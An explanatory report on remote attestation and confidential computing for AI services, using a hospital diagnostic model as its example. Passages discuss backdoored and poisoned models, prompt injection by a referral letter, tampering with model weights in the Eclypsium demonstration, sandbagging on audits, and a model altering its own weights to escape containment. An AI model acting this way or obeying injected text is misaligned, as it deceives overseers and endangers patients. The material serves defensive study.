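The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, covers only Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. Sardar and colleagues apply the same finding to the other products. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its project in July 2026. Privasys, another affected vendor, moved to a different method in September. Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI now reaches level 2. In their September update, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

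Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system and found other flaws in the attestation, which Meta fixed, but the review missed the relay. Miladinovic and colleagues say this was because the audit did not use formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of the protocol. An organisation that buys an audit should therefore ask whether it includes such an analysis.

Edgeless Systems also supplies software for Germany's patient record, but Sardar and colleagues do not list the channel between doctors' software and that record as affected.

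### Does the attack need a stolen key?

Most of the argument about these findings concerns the private key. Miladinovic and colleagues accept that the attack is real but say their protocol was secure as long as the key never left the trusted execution environment. Cocos AI also creates a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have to extract it during the handshake.

At a March 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Ionuț Mihalcea asked why the analysis covered only a leak of this one key. According to the minutes, IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Sardar replied that a key could leak briefly, or through the process that delivers it to the machine. Sardar and colleagues have since added weak random numbers as a cause. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, and an attacker may be able to guess a key made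 from them. Sardar and colleagues do not claim that this happened in any attested TLS product.

An attacker who can read a key from protected memory can probably read the scans there too, and so doesn't need a relay. But some attacks reveal little besides a key, such as StackWarp, which reconstructed a private key from faulty signatures, and attacks that exploit weak random numbers. A connection tied to the session's keys would give the hospital extra protection against these attacks. A report that contains only a nonce is much worse, because the relay that Sardar and colleagues describe for that case works without a stolen key.

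Official severity scores are a poor way to rank the dangers, because they partly reflect what each vendor promised to protect against. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives a score of 7.5 out of 10, assuming a complex attack by someone with local access. Sardar and colleagues compare this with 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. TEE.fail lets an attacker forge reports, but it has no score because the vendors consider physical attacks out of scope.

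### Repairing the connection

The key broker in the hospital example already resists the simplest relay, because only the genuine machine can decrypt the scan key the broker sends. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends a similar order of checking the machine, giving it a secret, and then building the connection from that secret. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells this approach, and argues that an impostor would never receive the secret because it could not pass attestation. This is true as long as nobody can forge a report or steal the key that protects the secret in transit.

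Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the evidence after the handshake, when the session's keys exist and the evidence can include a value derived from them. They believe this can reach level 3. The client must then hold back its data until the evidence has arrived and passed verification. Jonathan Hoyland, a cryptographer at Cloudflare, raised another problem at the March meeting. If a server attests several times during one session, the mechanism that carries the evidence does not guarantee that every report comes from the same device. A hospital that re-attests before each batch of scans would need another way to ensure that the device is the same each time.

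In *PRA-TLS*, a research design, protected programs on the same machine derive the same secret key from the hardware. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce and another has to decrypt it, and decryption fails if the request went to a different machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which adds attestation to each session without changing the application or its TLS library. That would suit a hospital that can't modify its medical software.

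The IETF has set up a working group, SEAT, to standardise attested TLS. Its charter does not allow it to change existing TLS messages or how TLS computes keys. The IETF wants formal analysis to proceed alongside the specification. In March, the group's chairs said it would adopt a document on use cases before choosing a solution.

Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues defend putting evidence inside the handshake in *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*. They say relay attacks can be stopped if the protected environment holds the TLS private key and computes the linking value itself, so that it never signs a value supplied from outside. Sardar and colleagues reply that the value in this draft includes no shared secret, so a relay attack is still possible, and that adding a check after the handshake would make the earlier one unnecessary. Another version of the draft came out in August, so a hospital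 buying a product in late 2026 has no finished standard to ask for. It can ask the vendor which value ties the evidence to the session and whether anyone has formally analysed the protocol.

### Open designs

Caliptra and OpenTitan publish the root of trust's circuit descriptions and the first code it runs, so outside researchers can look for flaws that a closed design would hide. Caliptra can also require signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner before it runs new firmware, so a vendor acting alone could not install a malicious version. OpenTitan lets a chip's owner install their own keys.

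A buyer still cannot see whether the factory built the published design. A carelessly designed debug connection elsewhere on the chip could also expose secrets that the root protects correctly. The surrounding processor usually remains closed. For example, an AMD server chip with Caliptra would still rely on AMD's own firmware to isolate confidential virtual machines.

OpenTitan is available as a separate chip made by Nuvoton, and Google chose Chromebooks for the chip's first large-scale use. Caliptra is aimed at data centres, where promises to adopt it are easier to find than lists of chips that contain it. An organisation that wants either one should name the design and version in its contract and ask to see a certificate chain from the actual part.

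### Can a public body escape foreign chip makers?

Some European public bodies want to use large clouds without exposing their data to foreign governments, and vendors offer confidential computing as the answer. In a statement quoted by Sardar and colleagues, Carina Hilt, spokesperson for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), said that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty". Hilt added that it does not remove dependence on other services, such as those that manage identities and keys. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies trust in the hardware maker as the core issue that better protocols do not resolve.

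Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. The US government could order one of them to sign special firmware, or forbid it to supply updates to a foreign customer. A European agency that keeps its keys in a hardware security module in its own building could still be exposed, because the rented processor has to use those keys to read the data.

The agency would depend on the non-European chip maker even with attestation switched off, because a server in its own basement contains the same processors. Confidential computing can reduce the cloud provider's power. A chip maker with a secret key normally has no access to the data centre, so it would need the provider's help to get at the data.

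That reply is fairly strong when the provider is European and the chips are American, because two organisations in different jurisdictions would have to cooperate. It is weak when both are American, since one government could compel both. Buying domestic processors would not remove the dependence on a chip maker. TLSLatch tests its design on processors from Hygon, a Chinese maker, so a Chinese hospital can avoid American chips. The hospital would then rely on a company under its own government, which some patients might not consider an improvement.

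### Signatures that age in silicon

A root of trust also depends on cryptography that may be broken while the machine is still in use. Most roots use elliptic-curve or RSA signatures, and a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. An attacker with such a computer could sign firmware as the chip maker or certify imitation chips. Measurements would be much safer because they rely on hash functions, against which quantum computers are far less effective.

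NIST published new signature standards in 2024 that resist all known quantum attacks. Their main cost is size:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Resists known quantum attacks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | No | Breaks if large quantum computers arrive |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Yes | Large keys and signatures |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Yes | Slow to sign |
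| LMS | About 50 bytes | About 1,500–3,000 bytes | Yes | Signer must never use the same one-time key twice |

LMS, which NIST had approved earlier, suits a chip maker that signs a few firmware releases a year and can keep a careful record of which keys it has used. It would be risky for a server that signs thousands of attestation reports, because a power failure or a restored backup could erase recent entries from that record. The server could then reuse a key, which can let an attacker forge signatures.

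Switching to quantum-resistant signatures is hardest at the start of the boot chain. The code that checks the first firmware is often in read-only memory and supports only the algorithms its designers included. An update can add quantum-resistant checks to later stages, but an attacker who can forge the first signature takes control before those checks run. The US National Security Agency wants national security systems to use only quantum-resistant signatures for software and firmware by 2030. A server bought in 2026 and kept for eight years would run until 2034, so its read-only code should already support a quantum-resistant scheme when it is bought.

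Some hardware roots of trust support quantum-resistant signatures. Caliptra's first version can check an LMS signature alongside an elliptic-curve one, and its second adds circuits for ML-DSA. OpenTitan can check SLH-DSA signatures when it starts. But a TPM already soldered to a board may not be able to use the quantum-resistant algorithms in the newest TPM standard.

Attestation reports need the same change. The certificate chain is only as strong as its weakest signature, so a new algorithm in the server does not help if the maker's root certificate still relies on an old one. Updating the encryption is more urgent for patient data, because an eavesdropper can record a session today and decrypt it once the technology exists. Germany's patient record already protects its connections against this, but that protection does not prevent forged attestation reports.

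If elliptic-curve signatures become forgeable in 2033, old evidence will also lose value, because an auditor will no longer be able to tell a genuine 2026 report from a new forgery. The hospital can guard against this by having a trusted service timestamp its stored records with a quantum-resistant signature while the old signatures are still secure.

Algorithms can also weaken when someone finds a better mathematical attack. Start-up code that requires two signatures based on different mathematical problems offers some protection, because an attacker would have to break both.

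## What does the proof say about the AI model itself?

A valid proof can show which AI model a machine loaded, but not whether that model is accurate, fair or safe. If the approved model was trained on falsified scans, its hash still matches the approved value. Researchers have used the same hardware to prove other facts, such as a model's test score or the data used to train it. These proofs make results harder to fake, but people still have to choose a good test and decide what score is good enough.

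### A hash identifies a model without judging it

Suppose somebody slips mislabelled scans into the training data of the hospital's diagnostic model, and the model learns to overlook one kind of tumour. The software company hashes the finished weights and the hospital approves the hash. The check then succeeds every day because the weights still match the approved hash, even though the model misses those tumours.

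A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan, and then gives an answer the attacker chose. Ordinary test scans don't contain the mark, so the model may pass its clinical tests as well as the hash check. The hash check also doesn't detect bias or inaccuracy, because they are part of the approved weights.

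A changed hash also doesn't show whether, or how much, the model's behaviour has changed. Companies often store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantisation, and the smaller file has a completely different hash. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the language model Llama 3.1. The 4-bit version answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

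### What the evidence usually covers

An AI service's answers depend on much more than the model's weights. The table lists the service's main parts and shows whether a hospital's attestation evidence would normally cover each one.

| Part | Does the evidence cover it? | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | Usually, at launch | Leak scans or disable other checks |
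| Container with the application | Only if it is in the launch image or the system measures it separately | The same |
| Model weights | Only if a measured program checks their hash | Alter any answer |
| Tokenizer, settings and chat template | Only if the check includes these files | Distort what the model receives |
| System prompt | Only if the operator fixes and measures it | Make the model leave out findings |
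| Later fine-tuning | Only if the check includes the added weights | Alter any answer |
| Retrieved documents | Rarely | Supply a false or outdated guideline |
| Tools on other machines | Rarely | Return false patient data |
| The user's prompt or scan | Not in a launch measurement | Mislead an unaltered model |

A tokenizer converts text into numbers that the model can process, and a chat template arranges messages in the format the model expects. Changing either can alter the model's answers even if the weights stay the same. NVIDIA therefore signs a list of file hashes for each model it publishes, covering every file, including the tokenizer and configuration files.

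A measurement can cover the system prompt, the standing instruction that a language model receives before the user's question. For example, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft Azure's confidential AI service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the program that runs it and the system prompt.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Developers often do this by adding a small file of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original file unchanged. A program that checks only the original file will still get the expected hash even if somebody has added an adapter that changes the model's diagnoses.

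The proof is harder to extend to retrieved documents because they keep changing. A hospital could require whoever maintains its treatment guidelines to sign them. This would keep out forged guidelines, but a signed guideline could still contain mistakes.

A hospital that uses a large model through the developer's ordinary online interface may get no evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four vendors' interfaces and found that none gave customers access to NVIDIA's confidential computing. Google sells confidential virtual machines, but its standard interface for Gemini doesn't offer protected execution. Anthropic has published a technical design for confidential inference, but a published design can't provide the evidence a customer needs from the machine that handles the request.

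Even measuring all of the software would not stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A referral letter might contain a line that tells the model to report no findings. The approved software would still pass the letter to the approved model, and every measurement would be correct.

### What can change after launch

A launch measurement describes the software only as it was at launch. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protected machine that still allows remote login. An administrator could wait until the machine had sent its signed hash, then log in and change the code. The software image therefore has to leave out remote login, keyboard and screen access, and restrict the messages that its applications can send.

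An attacker can also exploit a bug in an approved program. If the bug lets input data overwrite the program's record of where to return after a subtask, the attacker may be able to choose what the processor runs next. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites research that demonstrated this on a GPU. Because the program file and its hash were genuine, a check at loading time could not detect the attack.

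eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports another case. Researchers used a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software to reach Ollama, a program for running AI models, and changed a model's behaviour persistently.

Trask and colleagues are too optimistic when they speculate that attestation could help contain very advanced models. They suggest that if a model tried to change its own weights or the software around it, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. A launch measurement can't do that, as their example of the administrator shows. Another program would have to keep measuring the running system, compare the results with approved values and be able to stop the machine. The model would also have to be unable to tamper with that program.

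### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker who compromises the infrastructure a model runs on can alter the model's answers. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) states that such an attack can go undetected by traditional security controls.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that researchers remotely changed a model's weights and made it give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. Eclypsium said that such attacks take less than a minute, that users notice nothing, and that other makers' hardware has the same problem. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes a warning in Eclypsium's report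 that a subtle change could make a model that writes software favour insecure code.

Eclypsium and NVIDIA both have a commercial interest in the subject. Eclypsium sells monitoring for this kind of infrastructure and, according to a press release from Eclypsium (2025), had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups the previous December. NVIDIA announced a new security platform. However, two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and the basic point doesn't depend on the demonstration, because weights are data in memory and anyone who can write to that memory can change them.

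NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. That is a good argument for confidential mode, because without it anyone who took over the host could change the weights even after a perfect start-up. Confidential mode is much less useful against an attacker who has broken into the hospital's own virtual machine, because the GPU carries out commands from that machine.

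### Attested audits: trusting a test score

A regulator needs test results to find out how a model behaves. The company that owns the model often runs the tests itself, because it doesn't want to hand over the weights. In an attested audit, the test runs inside protected hardware, which signs the score and keeps the weights hidden from the regulator and the test questions hidden from the company.

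Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a procedure with three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the test machine, the company has it quantised inside a TEE. The TEE signs the hashes of both versions, which proves that one came from the other.
2. The company and the auditor each verify the TEE, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test, signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes this statement in a public log.
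3. When somebody later uses the model, another TEE checks that it has loaded the audited version. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit score.

They tried this with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic output. Nitro Enclaves had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU.

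Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure fits the unprotected run on an ordinary CPU. The protected run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU run's $0.12. They expect a version that uses protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about a factor of five.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several makes of hardware and each rely on the one they trust. That would make the score more credible, but a security breach of any one machine would then leak the weights and the questions.

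A score for the quantised model is also only an estimate of the full model's score; the two differed by 7.5 percentage points in the knowledge test. Some models may underperform on purpose when they recognise a test, which is known as sandbagging. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring, but the hardware would sign it even if the model had underperformed deliberately.

### A trial with a commercial model

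Trask and colleagues, many of them at Google, reported what they call the first such test of a company's secret model on another organisation's secret questions. Evaluators want to hide their questions because a developer might train the next model on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on one H100 in a confidential virtual machine in Google's cloud. The questions were designed to elicit harmful answers, for example about weapons or self-harm. They came from the reserve of a safety test by MLCommons, an industry group, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

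Both sides must approve all the code before it runs, but each may want to keep part of its code secret. The design therefore lets either side black out sections of its code, as long as the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions.

In the trial, this safeguard was incomplete. Gemini depends on Google's own software, and the team judged that rebuilding the model from open components would be too much work. As a result, some code was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system builds, because each build needs a private signing key.

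The biggest weakness is that Google had several roles. Trask and colleagues say the protection holds as long as the cloud provider and the hardware maker don't collude against the user. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, and AVERI wanted to hide its questions from the model's owner. A Google service also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google a good deal. A future test would be more convincing if it used another company's cloud and the evaluator ran the verifier.

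Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They cite an NVIDIA estimate that the slowdown is less than 5%. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had still rated proofs of this kind for regulators as needing research and development. The trial shows that one small commercial model can go through the process, but the team has not yet tried it on many GPUs, which the largest models need.

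### Property attestation: proving how a model was made

Property attestation extends the idea from tests to a model's whole life cycle. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the CPU signs statements of the form "this operation, with these inputs, gave this output". For a test, the statement contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score. For training, it contains hashes of the training data, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights. The signed statement also includes the GPU's evidence.

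A regulator can chain these statements together. One might show that a company fine-tuned model A on dataset B to make model C, and another that model C produced a particular answer. The system can also sign a statistic about a dataset, so a company could prove what share of its training scans came from each make of scanner without revealing any scans.

Large datasets cause a technical problem. They don't fit into protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the host controls, and the training program reads the records in random order. An ordinary hash of the records would depend on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore use a *multiset hash*, which hashes each record separately and multiplies the results:

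multiset hash = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n), modulo a large prime

Suppose three records have the hashes 2, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. The product is 70, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, regardless of the order in which the program reads the records. If the host replaces the second record with one whose hash is 6, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The real system uses a 2048-bit prime. It also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so the host can't supply record 5 when the program requests record 9. The method requires the program to read every record exactly once.

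The team tested the system on an Intel server with TDX and an H100. The table shows how long each task took with and without the signed statement, on a machine already in confidential mode.

| Task | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2, data on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
| Quantise Llama 3.1 8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
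| Knowledge test of Llama 3.1 8B, data in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 3% |
| The same, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single prompts | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Prepare a dataset, data on disk | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report smaller percentages because they divide the added time by the new total. Single prompts are slow because the system has to hash the whole model first, which takes about 27 seconds, but a long session requires this only once. Slow data preparation may matter less than it seems, since one statement about a dataset can be reused for every later training run.

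The researchers verified the protocol mathematically with a program called Tamarin, but the proof assumes that the hardware is sound. It excludes physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing, so an attacker who stole a key with TEE.fail could sign a false statement about a training run. To stop a company from picking its best result, the researchers suggest that the verifier issue challenges that expire and ask for whole chat sessions instead of single answers.

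A signed statement about training also does not show how good the data were. If the dataset contained mislabelled scans, the statement would prove that the company trained the model on exactly those scans. Once somebody noticed the errors, investigators could use such statements to find every model trained on that dataset.

### Control-flow attestation: checking a program while it runs

Property attestation covers an operation's inputs and outputs, while control-flow attestation checks the path a program takes through its instructions. A tool first analyses the program and maps which steps may follow each other. While the program runs, added code logs its steps, and a verifier compares the log with the map. If an attacker hijacks the program, the log contains a jump that is not on the map.

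WarpGuard, by Lindenmeier and colleagues at NVIDIA and two British universities, is the first such system to cover the CPU and the GPU together. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and logging each one would produce far too much data. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. The threads in a warp normally carry out the same instruction together, so WarpGuard makes one log entry per warp.

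It also records every program that the CPU starts on the GPU, along with the program's settings and the point in the CPU's code that issued the command. This matters because an attacker could swap one approved program for another. In the paper's example, the attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with a genuine model for a different task, which reports "no obstacle" most of the time.

The team reproduced the published GPU attack, and WarpGuard detected the illegal jump. The team argues that the design would also catch swapped programs and altered settings, but did not test those attacks. The prototype does not yet check the CPU's log, and someone has to compare the launch records with the rules by hand.

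The tests ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices. Eight image-processing models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard logged only the start of each function, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it logged every short block of instructions. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate. The lower range could be acceptable for a camera that needs only a few images a second, but probably not for a hospital that rents expensive GPUs. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code, so support for logging in future GPUs could reduce it considerably.

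WarpGuard relies on the operating system, the GPU's drivers and its own logging program being secure. On a rented server, it would therefore have to run inside a confidential virtual machine, where the operating system is part of the measured image. An attacker who hijacks a GPU program might also erase log entries before the CPU collects them. WarpGuard does not cover code that AI software, such as the widely used PyTorch, can generate while it runs.

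WarpGuard also does not cover attacks that change only data on the GPU. A model with altered weights follows the same path through the program but calculates with different numbers, so WarpGuard would probably miss the kind of change that Eclypsium demonstrated.

### Six failures at the hospital

Suppose the hospital has set everything up correctly. Its confidential virtual machine uses a GPU in confidential mode, a measured program checks the weights, and the key brokers release keys only to the approved image. The table shows what the hardware does about six possible failures, assuming nobody has broken the hardware.

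| Failure | Example | Effect of the hardware | Why, and what else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | An administrator copies the model from the server | Prevents | The host sees only encrypted weights. Somebody could still try to reconstruct the model from its answers, so the company should limit queries |
| Curious cloud operator | An employee of the provider tries to read scans from memory | Prevents | The host's software cannot read protected memory, though it can see when the machine is busy. The provider still has to guard the building |
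| Swapped model | The provider substitutes a cheaper model | Detects | The measured program finds the wrong hash and refuses to load the file |
| Poisoned data | Mislabelled scans enter the training set before approval | Leaves untouched | The poisoned model is the approved one. The company has to check its data and test for unusual behaviour |
| Prompt injection | A referral letter tells the model to report no findings | Leaves untouched | The approved model reads the letter as usual. The hospital has to limit what the model can do and have a person read the result |
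| Wrong diagnosis | The model misses a tumour that a radiologist would have seen | Leaves untouched | The model works as built. Only clinical tests and a doctor's review can catch the error |
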